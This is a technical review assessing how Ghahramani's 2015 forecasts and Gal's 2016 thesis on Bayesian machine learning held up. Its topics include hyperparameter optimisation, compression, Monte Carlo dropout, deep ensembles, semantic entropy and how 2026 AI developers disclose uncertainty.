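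The most famous use was in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its search procedure had settings that nobody knew how to choose, such as how to divide its thinking time between moves. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) estimate that testing five values for each of six settings, one setting at a time, would have taken 8.3 days on 400 graphics processors. With Bayesian optimisation, they played 50 games per candidate instead of 1,000 and used the surrogate to account for the extra noise.

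In two rounds of development before the match, a tuned version won 63.2% and 64.4% of its games against the untuned one. A version with a better formula for dividing its time between moves won 66.5% against one that spent a fixed 30 seconds per move. The best settings were often far from those people had found by hand, and some depended so strongly on one another that adjusting one or two at a time would never have reached the best combination. As development went on, the optimiser gave more and more weight to the neural network that judged positions and less to quick simulated games, which the team eventually dropped.

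This is strong evidence that the method works, though DeepMind compared the tuned program with its own defaults and not with the best settings another optimiser could find. The method also had only a supporting role. Chen and colleagues used it to tune the game-playing settings but not the training of the networks, because they already had fairly reliable ways of tuning that. AlphaGo Zero's settings also came from Bayesian optimisation, and its successor AlphaZero reused them, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Google built an internal tuning service, Vizier, whose standard method is a Gaussian process. But the networks these tools tuned were point estimates.

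Large language models are a harder case because the method needs dozens or hundreds of trials, but a developer can afford only one or a few full-size training runs. Developers therefore usually tune small models and extrapolate to large ones. Leading companies publish little about their tuning, so it isn't clear how much of it is Bayesian.

A test at small scale suggests that the older optimisers still held up in early 2026. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. They scored the results in bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better, and ran each method three times. Every method started from about 0.991:

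| Method | How it chooses the next trial | Best score (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | A language model revises some proposals of an evolutionary optimiser | 0.9739 |
| TPE | Models where good and bad settings lie | 0.9768 |
| Code-editing agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | A language model rewrites the training program | 0.9770 |
| SMAC | Uses a random forest as the surrogate | 0.9778 |
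| CMA-ES | An evolutionary optimiser with no help | 0.9785 |
| Random search | Chance | 0.9873 |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, with Qwen3.5-27B | A language model proposes values | 0.9904 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classical methods beat pure language-model agents. That is clearly true of the agent in the bottom row, but TPE leads the code-editing agent by only 0.0002, and both methods' scores varied by about ten times as much between runs. The classical methods' advantage seems to come from keeping track of past trials. TPE's settings ran out of memory on 11% of its trials. Two methods that replaced the surrogate with a language model ran out of memory on 48% and 61% of theirs, about as often as random search, although the model was given the full history.

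The table has two limitations. First, none of the methods uses a Gaussian process, so the comparison covers only relatives of the method that Ghahramani described, and CMA-ES, on which the winning hybrid relies, has no posterior over the function. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so a method that tied with it in March may well lose to a newer model by December. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) cites two comparisons that do include Gaussian processes. In one, Gaussian processes and SMAC were better surrogates than a language model. In the other, language models were competitive only when there were fewer than about a dozen features to adjust.

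The case for the Bayesian approach is stronger in laboratory science, because buying more processors doesn't speed up an experiment. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language-model agents choose which genes to alter or which molecules to test next. The agents did just as well when the researchers randomly shuffled the experimental results, so they were evidently relying on prior knowledge and learning nothing from the experiments. Gaussian-process optimisation and a simpler statistical method consistently beat the agents. A hybrid that took its first candidates from a language model and then searched among similar ones matched or beat the other methods.

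Ghahramani's statement that the best optimisers were Bayesian has held up well as a forecast. It is a hit if "Bayesian" means accounting for uncertainty in choosing trials, as the leading methods still mostly do. It is a partial hit if the term requires a posterior, since some of the best tuning methods don't have one. Laboratories would have lost something useful if nobody had worked on Bayesian optimisation after 2015, which can't be said of the methods in most of the other areas.

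### Data compression

With arithmetic coding, the standard technique for this kind of compression, a symbol to which the model gives probability p costs about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 costs 3, and one with probability 1/1,000 costs about 10. The costs add up over a file, so a text x₁, …, xₙ takes about

−log₂ p(x₁) − log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

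bits. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same predictions and uses them to decode the file.

How well a model compresses a file depends on how well it predicts the symbols. If nine symbols out of ten are *a* and the rest are *b*, a model that gives both letters even odds needs 1 bit per symbol. A model with the right probabilities needs 0.47 bits on average. An overconfident model that gives *a* a probability of 99% needs 0.68 bits, because each *b* then takes 6.6 bits. Like the Brier score, code length is a proper scoring rule for forecasts. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise says that how well language models compress depends almost entirely on the quality of their predictive distributions.

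This theory led Ghahramani to his firmest forecast, that future advances in compression would come from advances in probabilistic machine learning. His evidence was that some of the best compressors of 2015, such as the Sequence Memoizer, were equivalent to Bayesian models that grow more complex as they read more data. Advances did come, but from language models, which Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined with arithmetic coding in 2023. Their model Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) describes such results as a significant improvement on the best earlier algorithms for both text and images.

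These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and takes up far more space than most files it would be used to compress. But *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) cites experiments in which small pretrained models beat standard compressors even when the model's size was counted, though they did poorly on kinds of data that weren't in their training data.

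Speed is a bigger obstacle. *Diffuse to Compress* says language-model compressors have "severely limited throughput" because the network has to run again for every piece of text. Larger models compress better but need more computation, so *Information Capacity* (2025) ranks language models by how much they compress relative to the computation they use. According to *Diffuse to Compress*, a 2026 study by Nardone and Ferragina of 30 models on source code found that small models can be reasonably fast. Even so, the compression programs on ordinary computers don't use language models. Facebook's Zstandard, one of the most successful new compression programs since 2015, improves on older ones through careful engineering and has no neural network.

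The compressors Ghahramani praised were slow research programs that made very small files, which suggests that his forecast was about file size. If so, it is a hit on both the loose and the practical readings. It meets the practical one because the coder uses every probability, assigning few bits where the model's predictions are confident and many where they aren't. A critic could still cite Zstandard to call the forecast only a partial hit, since Ghahramani wrote about "future advances" in general.

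On a strict reading, the prediction failed, because a language model has no posterior over its weights. The model does adapt its predictions to the text it has read so far, much as a Bayesian would, and defenders might cite this in the prediction's favour, but nobody had to develop Bayesian models of sequences to get this behaviour. The theory that Ghahramani relied on has done better than the methods. Researchers now routinely evaluate language models in bits per byte, as Ferreira and colleagues did, which amounts to evaluating them as compressors.

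He also expected special methods for data that don't come in sequences, such as images. Researchers now try to reuse the general models instead. A language model takes in text and gives probabilities for pieces of text, while an image coder needs exact probabilities for pixel values. *LUMI* (2026) therefore adds an interface that translates between the two, so one pretrained model can do work that used to need a separate compressor.

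### Automatic discovery of models

The Automatic Statistician, a project of Ghahramani's group, took in a series of measurements over time and wrote a report about it in English. It started from simple building blocks, such as smooth curves, straight lines and repeating cycles, and combined them by fixed rules into a very large number of possible models. To choose among them it used the marginal likelihood,

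P(D | m) = ∫ P(D | θ, m) P(θ | m) dθ

which is the probability that model m gives to the data D, averaged over all the settings θ of its parameters. This measure penalises needless complexity without any extra rule. Suppose a simple model can produce only 4 possible data sets and a flexible one can produce 100, each with equal probability. If the real data are among those that both can produce, the simple model gave them a probability of 1/4 and the flexible one 1/100. The simple model therefore scores 25 times higher.

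The prototype's reports were 5 to 15 pages long. Ghahramani reproduces the start of one that breaks a series of measurements into nine parts, including a yearly cycle. According to the report, the first four parts explain 90.5% of the variation. It also includes a warning about statistically significant discrepancies between the data and one part of the model.

The AI systems for data science that Ghahramani cautiously forecast now exist. A general-purpose language-model agent can open a data file, write and run the analysis code, draw charts and explain the findings in ordinary English. It can do this for nearly any kind of data, while the Automatic Statistician prototype handled time series. Developers trained these agents to predict text and write code, which also made them good at data analysis. They did not build on the Automatic Statistician, and the agents would almost certainly be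 just as good if work on it had stopped in 2015.

The closest successors in spirit combine the two approaches by having a language model write a probabilistic program and an inference engine fit it. *RefineStat* (2025) restricts a language model to valid programs and has it revise them when statistical checks fail. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this more than doubled the share of programs that would run in NumPyro, a faster relative of Pyro. Without the restrictions, the same model wrote no valid programs for a task that needed a Gaussian process. These results are weak evidence of what the leading agents can do, because a model of that size is tiny by 2026 standards. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) describes a system that turns a plain-language description into a custom program for sampling from the posterior, though the program is slower than Stan in some cases.

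Because of these hybrids, the prediction was a partial hit in practice. An agent can fit a Bayesian model on request and report error bars from the standard methods it uses. But the part Ghahramani put at the core of the project, a principled account of how uncertain the system is about the choice of model, has mostly disappeared. The Automatic Statistician compared a great many candidate models on one scale, while a typical agent picks a sensible model, perhaps tries a few others, and writes a fluent justification that may not reflect any such comparison.

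### Personalisation

Hierarchical models help with estimates about people for whom there is little individual data. Suppose the average blood pressure in a population is 130, and a new patient's first two readings average 150. Those readings are noisy but still informative, so the estimate should fall between 130 and 150. If people differ from one another about as much as one person's readings differ from day to day, a hierarchical model estimates 143, two thirds of the way from the population's average to the patient's own. After twenty readings with the same average, it estimates 149. Each patient has a separate model, which relies less on other people's data as the patient's own readings accumulate.

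Ghahramani thought that recommendation systems would need such models too, but today's large recommenders work without them. They typically use one neural network trained on the behaviour of all their users. The network represents each user by a learned list of numbers, or takes the user's recent history as input, and then estimates the probability that the user will click on a given item. One user's behaviour still helps to predict the choices of people with similar tastes, but through the network's shared weights.

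The goal was therefore reached by another method, so the prediction is a miss on a strict reading. Each user's list of numbers could reasonably be called a small personal model, but it is usually a point estimate, which doesn't show that the estimate is less certain for a new user than for an old one. Some recommenders do estimate this uncertainty so that they can deliberately try out unfamiliar items, which is enough for a partial hit on the practical reading.

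Hierarchical models are doing well outside the technology companies. *brms*, an R package for fitting them in Stan from a single formula, had about 215,000 downloads in 2022 from the one server that Štrumbelj and colleagues counted. Ghahramani's argument is more convincing for medicine than for shopping, because a hospital can't collect a thousand measurements from every patient the way a video site collects clicks. But that half of the claim is too vague to score, because "personalised medicine" covers everything from genetic tests to drug doses and the review doesn't name an application that anyone could check.

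### GaussianFace

Ghahramani cited GaussianFace, which uses Gaussian processes to recognise faces, as better than both people and deep learning, although it lies outside the five areas. *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace* introduced the method in April 2014. LFW is a collection of photographs of public figures, and the test is to decide whether two pictures show the same person. GaussianFace was right 98.52% of the time, compared with 97.53% for people.

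GaussianFace's lead over deep learning lasted about two months. In June 2014 a deep network called DeepID2 reached 99.15% accuracy on the same test, and in March 2015 Google's FaceNet reached 99.63%, with about a quarter of GaussianFace's error rate. The review's comparison was therefore already out of date when *Nature* published it in May 2015.

Gaussian processes are also hard to train on large datasets. The computation needed to fit one exactly grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as much computation. Google trained FaceNet on more than 100 million pictures. Approximations reduce the computation, but nobody has made Gaussian processes competitive with deep networks for recognising faces at that scale. Ghahramani had set pattern recognition aside at the start of his review, so the claim about GaussianFace is an error about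 the state of the art in 2015 and doesn't count as a failed forecast.

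## What experiments showed about Gal's thesis and Bayesian neural networks

By the end of 2026, developers had mostly stopped training the largest neural networks with dropout, so using Monte Carlo dropout, the main method in Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis, usually required changing how those networks were trained. But experiments since 2016 largely support a more general idea in the thesis: if a network makes several predictions for the same input in slightly different ways, disagreement between them is a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Some of the most successful methods that use this idea aren't Bayesian.

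### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout is a way to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits its training data closely but predicts new data badly. Each training step switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that no unit can depend too heavily on a few others. After training, engineers normally leave all the units on. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) proposed keeping dropout active and running the network several times on the same input. Each run uses a different selection of units and gives a slightly different output, and the spread of the outputs measures the uncertainty.

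For a network that predicts a number, T runs with outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T give a mean and a variance:

E[y] ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

Var[y] ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − E[y]²

The last two terms of the variance are the spread between runs. The first, τ⁻¹, stands for noise in the data, and Gal derives it from the training settings:

τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ)

Here p is the probability of switching off a unit, N is the number of training examples, and λ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The length scale l expresses how smooth the modeller expects the predicted curve to be.

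Suppose a network runs five times on one scan and gives tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.95 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.75. The mean of their squares is 0.6005, and subtracting 0.75² leaves a variance of 0.038, so the standard deviation is about 0.19. (The noise term drops out because the outputs are already probabilities.) Five runs that all gave 0.75 would produce the same prediction with a standard deviation of zero.

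For classification, Gal also uses the entropy split described earlier for models A and B. The mean prediction of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.811 bits, while the five separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.666 bits. The difference of 0.145 bits is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the runs.

This is Bayesian because Gal proved that training with dropout and weight decay amounts to a form of variational inference. Each selection of units corresponds to a different setting of the weights, so repeated runs are like draws from an approximate posterior. Gal calls the approximation crude. He also notes that T runs need T times the computation of one, although parallel hardware can do them at the same time. The uncertainty isn't calibrated either, and its scale can vary from one data set to another, so he suggests comparing each case with a validation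 set. For example, a standard deviation of 5 is alarming if nearly all the validation examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2.

The gains in accuracy were small. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, averaging 100 runs reduced the error rates of three published networks from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. Gal saw no improvement on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

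Gal got better results with a language model of the time. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 78.4 to 73.4. But most of that gain came from a new way of applying dropout during training, which Gal had derived from the Bayesian theory and which reached 75.2 without repeated runs. The software libraries TensorFlow and Keras adopted this technique, so engineers could benefit from the theory without computing uncertainties.

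### Why the estimates stopped being free

Gal's "free" estimates depended on dropout, which has since become rare in large language models. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Dropout switched off half of the units when it was introduced in 2012, but only a tenth in the language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and Meta reported no dropout for LLaMA. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) describes dropout as "largely abandoned" in large language models. It adds that GPT-3 still used dropout and that Google's PaLM used it only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run. The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them, so there may be exceptions.

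The main reason is that overfitting is rarely a problem for a model that reads each piece of text only once. According to *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025), developers rely instead on weight decay and careful scaling. Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with different amounts of dropout. The models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar and answering questions. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training also hurt performance. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but developers of much larger models had already decided against dropout.

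This also weakens Gal's argument that deep learning was already approximately Bayesian, since it no longer covers most large language models.

Researchers can still turn dropout on. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) sets it to 10% in the attention layers of language models that may come with dropout disabled, measures uncertainty, and then restores the original settings. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) turns it back on in 19 models. The outputs then vary, but Gal's proof depends on training with dropout, so it gives no reason to treat the variation as a sample from a posterior if the model was trained without it.

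Dropout may yet return. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that developers increasingly train on the same text several times because good new text is running out, which brings back overfitting. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random and is already standard in large vision models. In more than 2,400 training runs, on models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, it reduced training computation by up to a quarter at a similar or lower loss. Their aim is speed, but running such a model several times with different layers skipped could in principle also help estimate its uncertainty.

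Controlled experiments in this area can show that one method predicts better or is better calibrated than another on the same data, but they can't show whether engineers will use that method or even keep the components it needs. For example, developers gave up dropout because it no longer helped their models to predict text. Tests of its uncertainty estimates would not have revealed that beforehand.

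### Dropout and deep ensembles on unfamiliar data

In Gal's example of the cat photo on a dog-breed website, a model's uncertainty should grow as inputs become less like the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether Monte Carlo dropout does this on a simple curve with a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The uncertainty of both Bayesian models grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The uncertainty from dropout stayed nearly the same everywhere and was sometimes lower where there were no data.

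These were toy problems, and the dropout networks for the curve had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely. But a two-dimensional test with 10,000 training points had the same result. The failure is also fairly serious, because an uncertainty estimate that doesn't grow far from the data is of little use for the cat photo. When the researchers combined several dropout networks trained from different random starting points, the uncertainty did grow in the gap.

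Different starting points are also the basis of deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a few months after Gal's thesis. They train several networks, five by default, on the same data and average their predictions. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different order. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. If network m predicts a number with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the variance of an ensemble of M networks is

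σ² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ²

where μ is the average of the means. This has the same form as Gal's formula, except that each network estimates the noise for itself and the spread is between separately trained networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks, including Monte Carlo dropout. The method involves training five networks instead of one. They presented it as a simple alternative to Bayesian networks and hoped it would lead to more interest in non-Bayesian approaches. An ensemble gives every network the same weight, regardless of how probable its setting is under Bayes' rule, so it approximates the posterior only in special cases. Its success therefore supports the practical reading of "central" but not the strict one.

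Three years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on images, text and online advertisements, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels each. They measured calibration by grouping predictions by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. If a network is right on 70% of the images it labels with about 90% confidence, the gap for that group is about 20 percentage points.

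Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions got stronger. The methods were about equally well calibrated under light distortion, but under heavy distortion the ten-network ensembles were the most accurate and the best calibrated. Dropout also tended to do better than temperature scaling, a popular non-Bayesian method that adjusts a finished network's confidence using extra labelled data. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply under heavy distortion, so good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration when the data change.

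Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles perform better only because they have more parameters. Networks with twice as many filters, the parts that detect patterns in an image, were no better under medium or heavy distortion, so the advantage seems to come from averaging separate networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though adding more helped up to 50.

On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method for normal images but clearly the best for heavily rotated or shifted ones. When the digit networks were given pictures of letters, most methods gave confident answers, the same mistake a dog-breed classifier makes when it confidently assigns a breed to a cat. The researchers also tried a version of Gaussian processes, Ghahramani's preferred tool for several tasks, but found it hard to train on 37 million advertisements or on ImageNet's thousand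 classes.

### Is the exact posterior any good?

Dropout and variational inference only approximate the posterior, so defenders of Bayesian networks could blame bad results on the approximation. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues challenged that defence in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They used careful sampling to get closer to the true posterior and found that it predicted systematically worse than simpler methods, including a single network trained in the ordinary way. The predictions improved considerably when they sharpened the posterior artificially with a temperature T:

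p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ) / T)

U(θ) is the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes, while a lower value gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates the weight on the settings that already score best. In the earlier example, models A and B had posterior weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which gave a tumour probability of 0.62. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 is like having ten times as much evidence. The weights become 0.98 and 0.02, and the prediction rises to 0.89, close to the point estimate's 0.9.

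The finding called the whole research programme into question. Wenzel and colleagues asked why researchers should approximate the exact posterior more accurately if it predicts badly.

Other researchers soon offered less damaging explanations. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argued that the usual priors imply far too many wrong or ambiguous labels. People have labelled the standard image collections carefully, so labelling the same picture again would add very little information. A cold posterior partly corrects for the unsuitable prior, and may represent what researchers actually believe better than the standard posterior. Adlam and colleagues note that in Gaussian process regression, a simple kind of model, every positive temperature gives exactly the posterior for some modified prior.

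Pavel Izmailov and colleagues then tried to settle the question in the title of their 2021 paper, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method behind Stan, and computed every step from the full training set instead of small random batches, which took hundreds of Google's specialised AI processors. The method is guaranteed to draw from the true posterior only if it runs forever, so any real run gives an approximation. The sampled networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and deep ensembles on normal test images, and they didn't need cooling. They did surprisingly badly on distorted images, which is awkward for Gal's argument because he most wanted Bayesian methods to help with unfamiliar inputs.

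As of 2026, the cold-posterior result is weak evidence against Bayesian networks in general. In the conference paper *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer write that later studies traced much of the effect to the choice of likelihood and to data augmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as mirrored ones. These copies aren't independent evidence, so the usual form of Bayes' rule doesn't handle them correctly. But augmentation is routine in training image networks, so anyone who wants to replace ordinary training with Bayesian inference still has to deal with the problem.

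### Newer results for sampling and variational inference

Recent comparisons disagree about which Bayesian method is best. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) tested variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks that had to learn a wavy curve from 500 noisy points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate for networks with a single hidden layer, but overconfident. When the network was wide, the true curve lay almost entirely outside the method's margins of error on inputs beyond the range of the training data. Going from one hidden layer to six made training more than 15 times slower with one type of unit and more than 30 times slower with another.

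Variational inference took less computation and gave better uncertainty estimates overall, but it failed badly in wide networks with sigmoid units, a common type, where the fitted distribution returned to the prior regardless of the data. Variational inference worked well in wide networks with ReLU units, the other type tested. Sheinkman and Wade combined several variational fits and got about the same accuracy as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with much less computation. This suggests that averaging over separately trained networks helps Bayesian methods as well as ordinary ones.

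Sommer and Rügamer are more optimistic about sampling. They say that it used to take 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training but now takes about as long as the training that precedes it. The newer methods begin with several networks trained in the ordinary way and explore the posterior around each of them in parallel. On one small prediction task, it took an ensemble of 35 networks to match samples gathered around a single trained network. They also collected results from larger networks:

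| Network | Parameters sampled | Measure | Other method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Log score, higher is better | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 90% (deep ensemble) | 91% |
| Vision Transformer, photographs | 22 million | Log score, higher is better | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Vision Transformer, photographs | 22 million | Accuracy | 77% (deep ensemble) | 77% |
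| Wide image network | 73 million | Calibration error, lower is better | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Recognising unfamiliar inputs, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text, lower is better | 4.20 (ordinary training) | 4.40 |

The log score is the average logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the right answer. For the Vision Transformer, the scores mean that the ensemble typically gave the right answer a probability of 37%, and sampling gave it 46%. Sampling therefore gave better probabilities, although it got no more answers right. The Llama 3 result is the most relevant to current AI. Sampling made the model much better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is what Gal wanted, but slightly worse at predicting English.

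Advocates of sampling chose these examples, and the last two networks were not compared with a deep ensemble. The results don't really contradict those of Sheinkman and Wade, who ran a general-purpose sampler and suspected that it had not explored the posterior properly. Together, the two papers suggest that sampling can work well on networks with tens of millions of parameters if it has good starting points.

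The remaining problem is that such a network must run all the sampled settings for every prediction, which according to Sommer and Rügamer can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as a prediction from an ordinary network. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set and, for language models, sampling only a small part of the weights, as in the Llama 3 test. They concede that the benefits for open-ended text are still unclear. In 2026, they still describe reliable uncertainty from Bayesian networks as an "unfulfilled promise", but they expect the field to fulfill it.

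### Semantic entropy

Gal's later work on language models does not use dropout or a posterior. Most of the methods above were designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they don't transfer easily because a language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers and the prompt determines the task. Two answers can also use different words and mean the same thing, so variation in wording is a poor measure of the model's reliability.

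Gal and three colleagues published a solution in the 2024 *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method samples several answers to the same question from the model and groups them by meaning, placing two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over these groups.

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the usual dose of a drug and gets ten differently worded answers. Six mean 50 milligrams, three mean 100 and one means 25. Counting each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 1.3 bits. If all ten meant 50 milligrams, the semantic entropy would be zero, even though the wording varied just as much.

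Semantic entropy, like Monte Carlo dropout, involves running one network several times and measuring how much the results disagree. Dropout changes which weights are used in each run, while semantic entropy keeps the weights fixed and relies on the randomness with which language models normally choose words. It therefore works on models trained without dropout. It fits the practical reading of "central" if someone acts on the result, but not the strict reading, because all the answers come from a single model.

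Semantic entropy can only catch errors that vary between answers. A model that has learned a false dose and repeats it every time gets a score of zero. The method also can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Gal's thesis compares a classifier that gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 in every run with one that gives 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. Only the second shows uncertainty about the model, but the labels sampled from either would be half dogs and half cats. Similarly, answers to "Name a good film" will differ in meaning even if the model has nothing left to learn about films, so the measure is most useful for questions that have one right answer.

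### Scoring the thesis

Gal's clearest evidence for a practical use comes from active learning, the choice of which examples to label next. He started with 20 labelled images of handwritten digits and added ten at a time. When he chose images at random, the network needed 920 labels to reach an error rate of 5%, compared with 340 when he used dropout to choose the images with the most uncertain predictions. This reduction was less than threefold, smaller than the "orders of magnitude" he expects from active learning in his opening chapter.

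Most of the reduction from 90 rounds came from using output probabilities, which doesn't require dropout. When Gal chose images by the entropy of the prediction, an ordinary network with no dropout in the selection step needed 53 rounds, and the dropout network needed 35. The measure of disagreement he tested is still in use. *Distilling What Matters* applies it in selective distillation, in which a smaller model learns from chosen parts of a larger model's output.

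The results for exploration are weaker. A program that learns by trial and error has to decide when to try something new, and Gal let it choose each action with a different random selection of units. In a simple simulated world, it reached a given level of reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard method, which tries random actions from time to time. Other researchers then tested his method on Atari games, and Gal reports that it scored higher than the standard method on seven games and lower on six. A third method, which makes promising actions more likely and needs no model uncertainty, beat Gal's method on eight games and lost on four.

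*Dropout-GRPO* (2026) puts dropout to a related use in language models. It turns dropout back on during reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce varied attempts at the same problem, but only as a source of randomness.

The thesis describes studies in which others had applied the method to medicine and driving by 2016. In one, uncertainty was high in the parts of brain scans where blood flow had changed the shape of the tissue. In another, a system that located a car from a photograph was more uncertain when other vehicles or pedestrians blocked the view, and its uncertainty was related to the size of its errors. These studies show that the uncertainty estimates contain useful information. To show that the estimates prevent harm, a study would have to compare the number of accidents or wrong diagnoses between a system that acts on them and one that doesn't.

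| Claim in the thesis | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing networks can give uncertainty estimates "for free" | Partial hit | True of networks trained with dropout, but not of most large language models |
| Model uncertainty reduces the labels needed in active learning | Partial hit | A clear saving on digits, but far from "orders of magnitude" over random choice |
| Model uncertainty speeds up exploration | Partial hit | Faster than the standard method in a simple world, but usually beaten by a simpler one on Atari games |
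| Model uncertainty "might be key" to safety in some uses, such as medicine and driving | Too vague to score | A single successful use would confirm it, and no number of failures could refute it |
| The framework will found "a new and exciting field of study" | Hit | Bayesian deep learning was still an active field in 2026 |

Gal's thesis as a whole was a partly correct forecast. It would rate lower on Monte Carlo dropout alone, because deep ensembles generally outperformed that method and it lost its main advantage when developers stopped using dropout. It would rate higher if Gal had claimed only that networks need some way to show when their predictions are unreliable, but many critics of deep learning agreed with that in 2016, so that forecast would have been much easier to get right.

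## Where deployed AI systems use uncertainty in 2026

No leading developer has documented a language model that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. The strongest models of 2026 compute probabilities for pieces of text from a single set of weights, and their developers publish little about how accurate those probabilities are. Probabilistic methods have had clearer successes in image generation and weather forecasting, where users want a sample from a distribution or the odds of different outcomes.

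### What developers disclose

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its training, tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has more than 200 pages but describes training in less than one. That description covers the sources of the text, "pretraining" on that text, and "post-training", the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, is just as brief about training, but adds that the model learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Neither description mentions a distribution over weights.

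This silence is only weak evidence, because companies leave out a lot. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can't rule out that a company averages several networks internally, such as to grade answers during training, or that it measures calibration without publishing the results.

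A commercial model that averages over a posterior is much less likely, because every answer would take several times the computation. Developers are instead competing on lower prices and faster output. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises a lower price than the previous version and output up to 30% faster.

Downloadable models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3 each come with a single set of weights. The many "experts" in some of these models are parts of one network that handle different pieces of text, not rival models that the system weighs against each other.

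Developers report some measures related to uncertainty. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without web access on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The model scored 0.57, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counted as neither. OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported factual errors and counted how often GPT-6 Astra made any error or repeated the reported one. Neither measure compares a model's confidence with its accuracy.

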